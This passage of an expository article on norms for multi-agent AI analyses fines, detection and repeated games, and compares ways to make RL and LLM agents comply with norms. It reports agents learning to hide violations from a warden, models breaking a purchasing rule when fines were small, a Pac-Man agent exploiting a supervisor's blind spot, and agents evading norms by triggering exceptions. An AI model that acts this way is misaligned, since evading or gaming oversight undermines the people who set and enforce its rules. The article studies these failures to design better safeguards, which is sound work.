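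Without a sanction, a harvester gets 5 rather than 3 by overharvesting if its neighbour shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if its neighbour overharvests. Overharvesting therefore *dominates* restraint, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Both harvesters overharvest and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The game is the prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs.

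### What a fine changes

Suppose a warden now fines overharvesters. An agent that cares only about its points will look at the expected fine f, which is the chance of detection times the size of the fine. The payoffs to one harvester become:

| | Neighbour restrains itself | Neighbour overharvests |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Overharvest | 5 − f | 1 − f |

Overharvesting gains a harvester 2 − f beside a restrained neighbour and 1 − f beside an overharvesting one. This gives two thresholds:

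- If f is below 1, overharvesting still dominates.
- If f is between 1 and 2, each harvester does best by doing the opposite of the other.
- If f is above 2, restraint dominates.

A fine below the lower threshold can be worse than none. With f = 0.5, both harvesters still overharvest and end up with 0.5 points each instead of 1, unless the warden returns the money. In the middle range, with f = 1.5, a lone overharvester keeps 3.5 points after the fine and its neighbour gets 0. Neither gains by switching; the neighbour, for example, would get −0.5 if it also overharvested. The same rule therefore restrains one agent and not the other, although both face the same payoffs. In another equilibrium, each agent chooses at random and restrains itself with probability f − 1.

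Experiments with simple learners are consistent with this. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes work by Chica and colleagues in which agents set prices on competing platforms using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A platform incurred a penalty whenever it priced above the market average. Collusion dropped sharply as the penalty rose and approached zero for large penalties. But the penalty was part of the learning rule, so the agents could not escape detection.

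### An agent that learns to hide

Suppose the fine is 5 and the warden catches half of all overharvesting. Then f is 2.5 and restraint dominates. If a harvester learns to hide its harvest and the chance of detection drops to 10%, f falls to 0.5 and overharvesting dominates again, even though the rule and the fine are unchanged. With a fine of 5, restraint dominates only if the warden catches more than 40% of violations, and below 20% the rule doesn't deter overharvesting. At 10% detection, the fine would have to exceed 20 for restraint to dominate.

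If only one harvester learns to hide, the other still faces an expected fine of 2.5 and restrains itself. The hider then gets 4.5 points and the honest harvester gets 0, which is worse than the 1 point it would have had without any rule. A norm that only some agents can evade therefore transfers points to them from the others.

Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence for cases where offenders respond to a sanction by changing how they offend instead of stopping. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and finds two documented analogues. If the only sanction is a penalty during training, it may teach evasion unless developers keep the behaviour they penalise separate from the signals they monitor.

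### Playing more than once

Harvesters that meet again can punish each other without a warden. Suppose each restrains itself until the other overharvests once, and then overharvests forever. The discount factor δ is the value of a point next turn relative to a point now, and can also be read as the chance that there will be a next turn. Permanent restraint brings 3 every turn, worth 3/(1 − δ). Overharvesting brings 5 now and 1 in every later turn, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5.

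A fine that is too weak by itself still helps here. With f = 0.5, the threat of retaliation is enough to secure compliance when δ is at least 0.375. But an agent that appears for a single task under a throwaway identity has a δ close to zero, so threats about later turns will not change its behaviour.

The argument also holds only if the harvesters don't know which turn is the last. If both know that it is turn ten, neither faces later consequences for overharvesting in that turn, so both do it. Then nothing they do in turn nine can affect turn ten, so they overharvest in turn nine too, and so on back to the first turn. This reasoning is called *backward induction*.

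Language models vary widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including this dilemma with the same four payoffs over ten rounds. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to 0% in round ten, the pattern of a player that builds trust and then exploits it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with the usual 10 to 20% for human players. A designer who relied on retaliation would therefore lose Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation in the last round, whereas an expected fine above 2 covers that round too.

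### Believing in the norm

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, the inner cost of a violation, weighted by the agent's belief in the norm, plays the same role in the harvest game as the expected fine. If the inner cost is 4 and the agent gives the norm a probability of 0.5, the weighted cost is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which equals the gain from overharvesting beside a restrained neighbour. The agent therefore complies when the probability is 0.5 or higher. Below 0.25, it overharvests whatever its neighbour does.

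In this model the two costs add up, so a small fine can only improve compliance, but real agents can respond differently. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required environmentally certified vendors, and the cheapest of these charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it returned to 100%.

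Okamoto and colleagues compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which a fine for late pickups led to more of them because parents treated the fine as a price. In the harvest game, an agent with an inner cost of 4 and a belief of 0.6 loses 2.4 by overharvesting, so it restrains itself. If the warden then announces a fine with an expected value of 0.5 and the agent treats it as the price of overharvesting, the inner cost disappears, the agent expects to lose only 0.5, and it overharvests. Adding a weak fine to a norm that agents already respect may therefore remove more deterrence than it adds.

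### When a system of norms is stable

Beliefs about norms also help agents predict one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use this to define when a set of norms can last. They start from *correlated equilibria*, in which agents coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none has an incentive to deviate. In their definition, the signal is the belief in a norm.

A correlated equilibrium is a *subjective normative equilibrium* if each agent expects to comply, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, with the norms it believes in. The agents may believe in different norms. If their beliefs have converged, the equilibrium is a *normative equilibrium*. If the shared belief also concentrates on one set of norms, that set is stable.

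Suppose both harvesters give the restraint norm a probability of 0.9. If the inner cost of a violation is 4, it comes to 3.6 when weighted by that probability, so both restrain themselves, and each sees the other comply, which confirms the belief. If both start at 0.2, the weighted cost is only 0.8, so both overharvest and the belief falls further. Between 0.25 and 0.5, one harvester may comply while the other does not, and the belief can rise or fall. A norm that would benefit everyone can therefore fail because too few agents expect it to hold.

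High violation costs can stabilise bad norms as well as good ones. Suppose both harvesters believed the norm was to overharvest every turn. An agent that restrained itself would get 0 minus the inner cost of 4, so both would keep overharvesting for 1 point each. In one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three agents that started with no norms watched one another, tried out possible norms and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms were "silly", meaning they served no function, and the researchers think the inner costs were probably responsible.

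They also argue that motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people, since designers can often make machines want to comply. The purchasing experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because all twelve models had the rule in their instructions and each broke it under at least one realistic condition.

### Who pays for the sanction

The calculations above assumed that a warden watches the harvesters and punishes overharvesting. Suppose there is no warden, but a harvester can give up 1 point to make a neighbour that has overharvested lose 3. A certain loss of 3 would outweigh the 2 points gained by overharvesting, so the threat would work if the neighbour believed it. But a harvester whose neighbour has just overharvested has 0 points, and punishing would leave it with −1. If the two never meet again, it has no reason to punish.

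Repeated interaction gives an agent a reason to punish, because punishing now may lead others to show restraint later. In a larger group, however, each agent would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. If one of ten harvesters overharvests and another punishes it, the punisher loses 1 point, while the other eight get the same benefit and lose nothing. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) calls an agent that cooperates but does not punish a *second-order free rider*. Punishment is thus a second dilemma on top of the first. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but doing so also loses points, so the same problem arises one level up.

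*Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out that when everybody cooperates, punishers and non-punishers behave identically. Nothing then favours the punishers, and their numbers can drift down by chance until an overharvester goes unpunished. A group with 100% compliance may therefore have lost the ability to enforce its norm.

One remedy is a *punishment pool*, a fund for policing that agents pay into before the game starts. Non-payers can then be identified even when nobody breaks the main rule. According to *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), however, a pool lasts only if it also sanctions non-payers, and severely enough that they cannot prevail. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) found that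 a matching fund that rewards cooperators can lead to a pool even in very large populations, where one would otherwise rarely appear. The reward fund later disappears and the pool remains.

These models all describe agents that copy whatever earns more. Language models can fail in the opposite way, by punishing too much. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran groups of four agents that could contribute to a common pool and then spend 1 point to remove 3 from another agent. In human experiments, this option raises contributions. It lowered final contributions in four of the nine language models where the comparison was possible, by as much as 53% of each agent's endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. The study tested small open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics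 card, and larger ones may do better.

A paid warden also has incentives. In the *inspection game*, a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to check. Suppose a harvester gains 2 by overharvesting and pays a fine of 5 if the warden is watching. Watching costs the warden 1, and catching an offender earns it 4. There is no equilibrium in which both stick to one choice. If the harvester always complies, the warden stops watching, and then the harvester overharvests.

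In the only equilibrium, the warden and the harvester each randomise so that the other is indifferent between its options. The warden watches 2/5 of the time, which is the gain from overharvesting divided by the fine. The harvester overharvests 1/4 of the time, which is the warden's cost of watching divided by its reward. Doubling the fine to 10 would halve how often the warden watches but leave the rate of overharvesting unchanged. Halving the cost of watching would cut overharvesting to 1/8 of the time.

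*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that the game's standard result, that larger fines do not reduce crime, is fragile. In its simulations, citizens and inspectors copy better-off peers, and in a finite population chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies. Crime is more likely to die out when fines are high or barely above the gain from crime than when they are in between. When inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the fine makes no difference. Because the agents only imitate, a strategy that has died out can never return. Software agents that sometimes try random actions would bring it back, so the standard result may well be the better guide for them.

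### How conventions emerge, and why some are poor

When harvesters meet repeatedly, mutual restraint and permanent overharvesting can both be equilibria, and a population may settle on either. Suppose δ is 0.75 and harvesters play long games in pairs. Some are retaliators, which restrain themselves until their partner overharvests. The rest always overharvest. The average payoffs per turn, weighted towards earlier turns, are as follows.

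| | Against a retaliator | Against a constant overharvester |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliator | 3 | 0.75 |
| Constant overharvester | 2 | 1 |

Retaliating earns more than overharvesting only if more than 20% of the population already retaliates. Below that share, agents that switch to whatever earns more will all end up overharvesting, earning 1 point a turn instead of 3, and no single agent can change that outcome. With a δ of 0.9, the threshold falls to about 6%.

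Most simulations of emerging conventions use simpler games in which agents only have to match one another, as when drivers choose a side of the road. Each agent plays against a random partner, learns from its own rewards and cannot observe the whole population. *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. These studies commonly use Kittock's criterion, which counts a norm as having emerged once at least 90% of the agents choose the same action.

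Conventions take longer to spread through a network when some agents are many links apart. Separate clusters can also settle on different *sub-conventions* that persist for a long time, since most agents meet only others from their own cluster. Letting agents change their connections helps to dissolve these sub-conventions.

In most of this work, two actions either fit together or clash, so any convention that emerges is as good as any other. Abeywickrama and colleagues add conventions that work but give a lower reward than the best one. In their example, a self-driving car turns out of a side road while another car approaches. If it pulls out into a short gap, there is no crash, but the other driver has to slow down. Agents that learn from rewards can settle on this convention because it brings some reward and trying alternatives is risky.

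Language models can form conventions too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of them play the *naming game*, in which two agents at a time each propose a name and succeed if the names match. The populations settled on shared names without central coordination. They also favoured some names over others even when the individual agents had no initial preference, so testing agents one by one would not have revealed the bias.

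Critics replied that the models may only be reproducing experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the naming game as a standard setting in which to compare models with people and theory, and points to the collective bias. Bin Tareaf's results support a position in between, that the agents had to negotiate but started from a shared preference. In six of his twelve models, groups of 24 agents had a convention by 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his test could detect one. All the agents had seen the ten names in the same order. When he shuffled the list for each agent, the five fastest models for which he had full records still agreed on the same names but needed 75 to 129 interactions, compared with about 2,000 in the classical naming game.

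In human experiments, a committed minority must make up between 21 and 25% of the group to overturn an established convention. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate this share, two needed 20% and the other five needed 30% or more.

Treating any of this as evidence about norms is a general problem because, as Beheshti (2014) notes in *Normative Agents for Real-world Scenarios*, agents in repeated-game models have no sense of what others expect of them and do not distinguish a strategy from a norm. Two retaliators that restrain themselves look just like two agents that believe in restraint until the last turn, when the retaliators would overharvest.

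### Do language models play the game at all?

The main objection to this analysis is that language models are not consistent reward maximisers. *Deviant Machines* declines to ascribe a utility function to them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds that current agents depend heavily on context and are not very strategic. An agent may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only because it is bad at pursuing its goal or recognises a famous game, and its cooperation would then be falsely reassuring.

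There is good evidence that payoffs alone do not determine whether a model cooperates. Bin Tareaf used the same payoffs as the harvest game and found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In a version where cooperation was always the better choice, another model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the familiar version of the game.

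In the study by Okamoto and colleagues, three models complied with a strictly worded rule at least 90% of the time, whatever the fine. But compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models when the rule was worded neutrally, the fine was small and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. The expected fine does not depend on the deadline. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a cue meant to discourage cheating reduced cheating from 95% to 43% in Kimi K3 but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

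Equilibrium analysis can still show which rules agents would gain by breaking, even if it cannot predict what a given model will do. When f is 0.5, any agent that weighs gains against losses will find overharvesting profitable. Some models already weigh them. Gemini 3 Flash broke the purchasing rule when the expected fine was below the saving and kept it when the fine was well above it. More such agents are likely to appear, since training on rewards encourages this behaviour and owners tend to keep the agents that earn more.

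This reply seems right, but the calculation can only identify bad rules. A rule that passes may still fail with an agent that misreads it or is in a hurry. The result also depends on which agent the designer assumes, so a cautious designer would work out f for the agent that is best at hiding, in its last turn, with no inner cost.

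## How do agents plan and learn when the norms are given?

An agent that knows the norms still needs a way to act on them while it pursues its own reward. The four main methods are to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, limit how many violations the agent may commit on average, filter out forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and give the agent a planner that treats each obligation as a goal. All four can work when compliance is easy, but they lead to different behaviour when every course of action breaks some norm.

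### A river that the cleaner cannot reach lawfully

Suppose pollution in the orchard's river passes 30%, so the cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. A neighbour's land lies between the cleaner and the river, and a norm forbids stepping on a neighbour's cell that holds an apple. An agent that steps on an apple eats it and gains a point. The cleaner has three plans:

| Plan | Steps to the river | Apples eaten | Forbidden cells entered | River cleaned in time |
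|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | – | 2 | 0 | No |
| Long path | 16 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Short path | 12 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The two apples at home ripen just before the deadline, so a cleaner that leaves for the river misses them. If the community also minds a dirty river much more than a stolen apple, a sensible cleaner takes the long path.

### A penalty in the reward

The simplest method changes what the agent maximises:

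1. After each action, check the agent's history against every norm.
2. Subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation.
3. Let the agent learn or plan with the new reward in the usual way.

With a penalty of 1 per violation, staying is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and each path is worth 0, so the cleaner stays at home. No other penalty makes the cleaner take the long path if it is the same for both norms, because staying and the long path each involve one violation and staying brings one more apple. If the penalty is below 0.5, the short path is the best of the three.

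The designer can instead set the penalties at 1.5 for each trespass and 3 for the dirty river. Staying is then worth −1, the long path −0.5 and the short path −1.5, so the cleaner takes the long path. But if ten apples ripen at home instead of two, staying is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the cleaner neglects the river again. The agent adds up apples and penalties, so enough apples can outweigh any finite penalty.

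To deter every violation, a penalty must exceed the most the agent could gain from one. Designers rarely know this amount, and it grows with how far ahead the agent looks. If a trespass opens a patch that yields a one-point apple at every step, it is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, where γ is the discount factor. That is 10 points if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. Discounting also shrinks late penalties. With γ at 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its size. This makes obligations easier to ignore than prohibitions, because ignoring an obligation becomes a violation only at the deadline.

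An agent rewarded for obeying a rule, rather than penalised for violating it, can earn the reward when the rule does not apply. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. An if-then statement is logically true whenever its condition is false, so an agent rewarded whenever the rule holds also earns the reward when no pedestrians are there. The method AIhub describes can also assign one reward to an obligation and a different one to the duty that arises when the agent breaks it.

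Penalties also work for norms that the software has inferred. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) adds these penalties to a learning agent's reward and lets the system form exceptions to the constraints it has already learned.

### A limit on expected violations

A designer may find it easier to say how many violations are tolerable than what each should cost. The agent then maximises its expected reward on the condition that

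E[V_ν] ≤ d_ν for every norm ν,

where V_ν is the number of times the agent violates norm ν in a run and d_ν is the limit. A common way to solve this is to let the penalties adjust themselves:

1. Set a limit and a starting penalty for each norm.
2. Train the agent for a while with these penalties.
3. Count its average violations. Raise the penalty for each norm that is over its limit, and lower the penalty for each norm that is under it.
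4. Repeat until the penalties settle.

If the limit is zero for a dirty river and one for trespass, only the long path meets both limits, no matter how many apples ripen at home. More apples just raise the penalty for the dirty river during training. If both limits are zero, no plan meets them and the penalties grow without bound.

Because the limit applies to the average number of trespasses, an agent with a generous limit trespasses more than it needs to whenever that increases its reward. With a limit of two trespasses, the cleaner does best by tossing a coin between the short and the long path. This gives it two trespasses and two apples on average, although one trespass would have been enough to reach the river.

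Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a related method that scores reward and violations separately. For each action, the agent learns two *Q-values*, which estimate what follows if it takes the action and then acts well. One is for the task, and the other counts −1 for every violation. Among the actions with the best violation score, the agent takes the one with the best task score.

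The two scores are never combined, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. Doubling it would double every violation score but leave their order unchanged. If the designer caps the violation score at, say, −1, all actions that score −1 or better count as equal on that score, so the cap limits how much violation is tolerated.

Without a cap, staying and the long path tie at one violation each, and the cleaner stays for the extra apple. So this method also requires a ranking of the norms. Strict priority can also stop an agent from doing anything. Neufeld trained agents to play Pac-Man, a maze game in which eating ghosts earns points, under a norm against eating them. In a large maze, the agent that put compliance strictly first stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the norm.

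### Supervisors and shields

Another approach is to leave the reward alone and restrict the agent's choices. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" is a separate program that runs at each step:

1. It receives the current state and the available actions from the agent.
2. It translates the state and the norms into a deontic logic whose rules can have exceptions.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
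4. If no actions are left, the supervisor returns those that break the fewest norms, the "lesser evil".
5. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

A *shield* also filters actions, but it uses a model of the environment to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation later, and it blocks the risky ones.

The supervisor handles the cleaner badly. Stepping onto the neighbour's cell breaks a norm at once, while staying breaks none until the deadline, so the supervisor blocks both paths until it is too late to meet the deadline. Neufeld describes the same weakness with a self-driving car whose route ends at a private road. The supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road. If the street leading there is one-way, the car by then has to either trespass or reverse illegally.

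A shield would detect in advance that every plan breaks a norm, but it would still need a ranking of the violations by severity. How the designer words its task also matters. If the shield only ensures that the river can still be cleaned in time, it allows the cleaner to wait at home until step 8. The long path is no longer an option after step 4, so the cleaner would have to take the short one and enter three forbidden cells.

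The lesser-evil rule works well when a violation is unavoidable at the next step. For example, Pac-Man can get stuck in a corridor between two ghosts, where moving either way means eating one. Neufeld proved that under the basic norm only two kinds of position leave Pac-Man without a compliant move. Adding a second norm that protects the blue ghost means that eating it breaks two norms instead of one. In 1,000 games with both norms, Pac-Man ate about 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones.

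Another of Neufeld's experiments resembles the cleaner's case. A norm forbids a merchant from entering dangerous places, but it cannot leave its home area without entering one. A second norm obliges it to negotiate if bandits attack, which it can do by handing over its goods. Under the supervisor, the merchant entered the unavoidable dangerous place, gave up its goods, and later took a safe route around the next one. An agent that had learned from violation penalties, without a supervisor, took the same path but fought the bandits, because fighting and negotiating drew the same penalty and fighting earned more reward. To fix this, Neufeld proposes counting how many norms each action breaks.

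### Why a filter needs a correct model

A filter can only block violations its model of the world predicts. Neufeld tested what happens when the model is wrong, using a small maze with one ghost. In the table, "norm-first learning" is the method with two separate scores.

| Setup | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor after training only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
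| Supervisor during training only | 54.8% | 223 | 0.478 |
| Supervisor during and after training | 80.5% | 417 | 0.138 |
| Norm-first learning, no supervisor | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-first learning, supervisor after training | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

When the supervisor worked only after training, the agent complied perfectly but played badly, because it had learned its Q-values in games where it was free to eat ghosts. In a larger maze, where Pac-Man has more room to avoid ghosts, the supervisor did not reduce the share of games won.

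When the supervisor was active only during training, the agent never tried the forbidden actions, so their Q-values stayed at zero. After training, in positions where every permitted action had a negative value, the agent ranked the forbidden ones higher.

The agent that had the supervisor throughout still ate a ghost about once in seven games, and the supervisor recorded no violations. Eating a power pellet makes ghosts edible, and in this version of the game the change happens after Pac-Man moves but before the program settles collisions. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach the pellet together, Pac-Man therefore eats the ghost. The supervisor did not account for this, so it allowed the move, and the agent learned to do it on purpose for the points. When Neufeld added a norm against entering the pellet's cell, the agent ate no ghosts and still won 81.2% of its games. An agent that trains with a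 faulty filter can therefore learn to exploit the filter's errors.

### Other sources for the filter's norms

A filter needs someone to supply its norms. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, extract them from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats those actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden, then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted ones.

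This left the agent little to learn on the task of fetching a shopping basket, because 278 of the 349 states in which it had to act had a single obligatory action. The agent completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner with a penalty of 50 per violation needed about 1,500 runs to do well. Scheutz and Little report that their agent never violated a norm, while the penalised learner violated norms during training and sometimes afterwards.

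The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The demonstrations came from an agent that had learned by trial and error with penalties, so the violations happened earlier, while that agent was training. The supermarket was also deterministic, so every action had its expected effect. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that chance could put the agent in a state that no demonstrator had visited, where it would treat every action as forbidden and would not know how to get out.

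*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 thesis, gives a reinforcement learning agent advisors that represent stakeholders who disagree, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The advisors put forward arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. For example, an emergency might be an argument against applying a speed limit. A reasoning program determines which arguments prevail, and the agent receives the resulting judgement during training. Writing all these arguments by hand would be laborious, so the thesis adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. It tests the agent in four versions of a grid game in which a taxi carries passengers, and compares the violations and reward that result from two rules for choosing actions.

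### Obligations as goals

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents plan in two modes, one for collecting reward and one for fulfilling obligations. The paper subtracts violation costs in one equation and adds them in another, which is consistent only if the costs are negative numbers in the second. Here, every cost is a positive number and the agent subtracts it. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. In reward mode, it plans to eat as many apples as possible, minus the costs of its actions and of breaking prohibitions. It ignores obligations.
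2. When the trigger of an obligation fires, it adds the obligation to the end of a queue and switches to obligation mode.
3. In obligation mode, it plans to reach any state in which the first obligation in the queue is fulfilled. Its reward for a step is

   R = [1 if the required result now holds] − c − Σ C(ν) · ν,

   where c is the cost of an action, C(ν) the cost of violating prohibition ν, and ν is 1 if the step violates it and 0 otherwise.
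4. Once it has fulfilled the obligation, it takes the next one from the queue. If the queue is empty, it returns to reward mode.

In both modes, the agent has to estimate how good each state is. Ordinary dynamic programming would calculate a value for every possible state of the orchard, and there are far too many. The agents use *real-time dynamic programming*, which updates only the states that the agent could soon reach:

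1. Start from the current state s and calculate the value of each action a as Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where T gives the probability of each next state s′ and V is the current estimate of how good that state is.
2. Set V(s) to the highest of these values.
3. Simulate the best action, move to the resulting state and repeat, up to 20 steps ahead.
4. After several such simulations, take the action with the highest value in the real orchard.

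With the published settings, a single trespass cancels the reward for cleaning the river. Each action also carries a penalty of 0.01, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the reward to about 0.2 over the 16 steps of the long path, so the cleaner stays at home.

The result changes if fulfilling the obligation is worth 2 and the planner does not discount. If we ignore the small negative reward for each action, the long path is worth 2 − 1 = 1, staying is worth 0 and the short path is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The cleaner takes the long path, even if a hundred apples ripened at home, because apples do not count in obligation mode.

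The planner therefore handles this case best, once the designer has made a clean river worth more than one trespass. The constraint also leads to the long path however many apples there are, but only if the designer knows in advance that one trespass is enough. The penalty method works until apples become plentiful. The supervisor fails unless it has both foresight and a ranking of the norms.

In reward mode, the planner does not prepare for obligations that are about to arise, so a cleaner may wander far from a river that is 29% polluted. In obligation mode, the reward does not include the deadline, so the agent hurries only because of discounting and action costs. Like a shield, the planner relies on its model of the world, which must also predict the other agents' behaviour.

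In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, three agents practised either a full set of five norms or none, while a fourth agent learned by watching them. With the norms, the group's total reward rose steadily and few apple fields dried out, whereas fields dried out quickly without them. The obligations to clean the river helped most. The prohibitions on picking from sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because leaving an apple also meant giving up its reward.

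### Agents with an adjustable attitude to norms

The methods so far fix how much weight an agent gives compliance. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let a human controller change that weight during a run. They write norms in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which states when an action is permitted or obligatory and can rank rules that have exceptions. Their software translates the norms into *answer set programming*, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds one, in this case a plan.

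Their example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations that has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. It has three behaviour modes:

- **Safe**: the robot moves only through low-risk locations and prefers actions that the norms explicitly permit.
- **Normal**: it may also use medium-risk locations, and it prefers short plans.
- **Risky**: it ignores the norms and takes the shortest plan.

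The robot needed 14 actions in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky, where it collected silver first and gold last. In another run, the controller switched the robot from Safe to Normal after three actions and to Risky after seven, and the robot finished in 10. The robot makes a new plan after each switch, and the software evaluates earlier actions under the mode in force when the robot took them.

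Glaze and Inclezan suggest that policymakers could use such simulations to see how a norm affects agents with different attitudes before adopting it. The modes distinguish these attitudes only coarsely. Safe and Normal modes rule out every violation, so the cleaner would have no acceptable way to reach the river, while in Risky mode it would take the short path through three forbidden cells. A mode in which the agent breaks as few norms as possible would be a useful addition.

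*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) combines answer set programming with Q-learning in an extended version of the grid game FrozenLake, which has moving obstacles and actions with uncertain results.

### Principles instead of rules

A designer can also give agents ethical principles instead of a list of norms. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, do this with a method called PriENE. Each agent learns from its own reward, which represents egoism, and three principles adjust it. Utilitarianism favours a higher total for the group, maximin a better position for the worst-off agent, and egalitarianism a more equal distribution.

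After each action, the agent compares the group's well-being before and after according to each of the three principles. Each comparison yields a positive, negative or neutral sanction that the agent applies to itself, and the agent adds the average of these sanctions to its reward. PriENE is thus a form of the penalty method in which the penalty depends on an action's effects, so it needs no list of forbidden actions.

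Woodgate and Ajmeri tested this in a simulated berry harvest. Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, some colours are more plentiful than others, and agents can throw berries to one another. PriENE groups had the lowest inequality, with a Gini index (0 means perfect equality) of 0.37, compared with 0.38 for purely egalitarian groups and 0.48 for utilitarian ones. They also survived longest. Their poorest agents had 2.81 berries, more than in maximin groups (2.09) but fewer than in egalitarian ones (3.23).

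The results are preliminary, and some of the gaps are too small to mean much without a measure of how much the runs varied. Groups following a principle did not always score best on the measure that principle targets. Maximin groups collected more berries in total than utilitarian groups, 79.5 against 77.1, although only the utilitarian groups aimed to maximise the total. Putting a goal in the reward does not guarantee that agents learn the best way to reach it.

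Principles can apply to situations that no rule covers, but they also miss distinctions that rules make. A utilitarian cleaner would see nothing wrong with the short path, because the number of apples eaten is the same whether the cleaner or the neighbour eats them. PriENE agents also need to know how well everyone else is doing, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### Explicit norms or learned behaviour

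The main argument for explicit norms is that people can inspect them, whereas a learned policy contains only numbers that favour one action over another. Neufeld's supervisor stored a report whenever it could not avoid a violation, and these reports made it possible to reconstruct the position and identify the norm at fault. Scheutz and Little add that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify its actions, even when the norms conflict.

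Explicit norms are also easier to change. Under a supervisor, a new norm takes effect at the next step, while an agent that learned from penalties has to train again, which may not be enough. Neufeld gave a penalty-trained Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, and it kept avoiding both. The agent's input counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so it could not learn a norm that depended on colour. Once the input distinguished the colours, the agent ate about 0.8 blue ghosts per game and almost no orange ones.

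The argument for learned behaviour is that rules are incomplete. Nobody can list every situation in advance, even in a tiny maze, as the power pellet example showed. Logical systems also struggle in large environments where the results of actions are uncertain. Agents could instead learn from human conduct, but Neufeld objects that nobody can verify that the demonstrations are ethical.

The two approaches work better together. The best result in the small maze came from an agent that had learned to comply and also had a supervisor. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, producing compliant behaviour is generally harder than recognising it. The agent can therefore learn the harder task, while explicit norms are used to check its behaviour.

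The combination also creates a new risk, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls *norm avoidance*. A learner can get around a norm without breaking it, for example by bringing about the exception that cancels it. If the cleaner may leave the river whenever another cleaner is at work, it can learn to lure a second cleaner there and go back to the apples. The supervisor would record no violation. Designers who write an exception therefore have to check whether the agent can trigger it.

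## How do agents learn norms that nobody has told them?

An agent that joins a community rarely gets a list of its norms, so it needs normative competence. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University divides this competence into three abilities: noticing a sanction, working out which behaviour caused it, and adjusting one's own behaviour accordingly. Researchers have tried to build agents with this competence by having them infer norms from what others do, learn from who gets punished, or reason about the community in ordinary language.

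### Inferring norms from what others do

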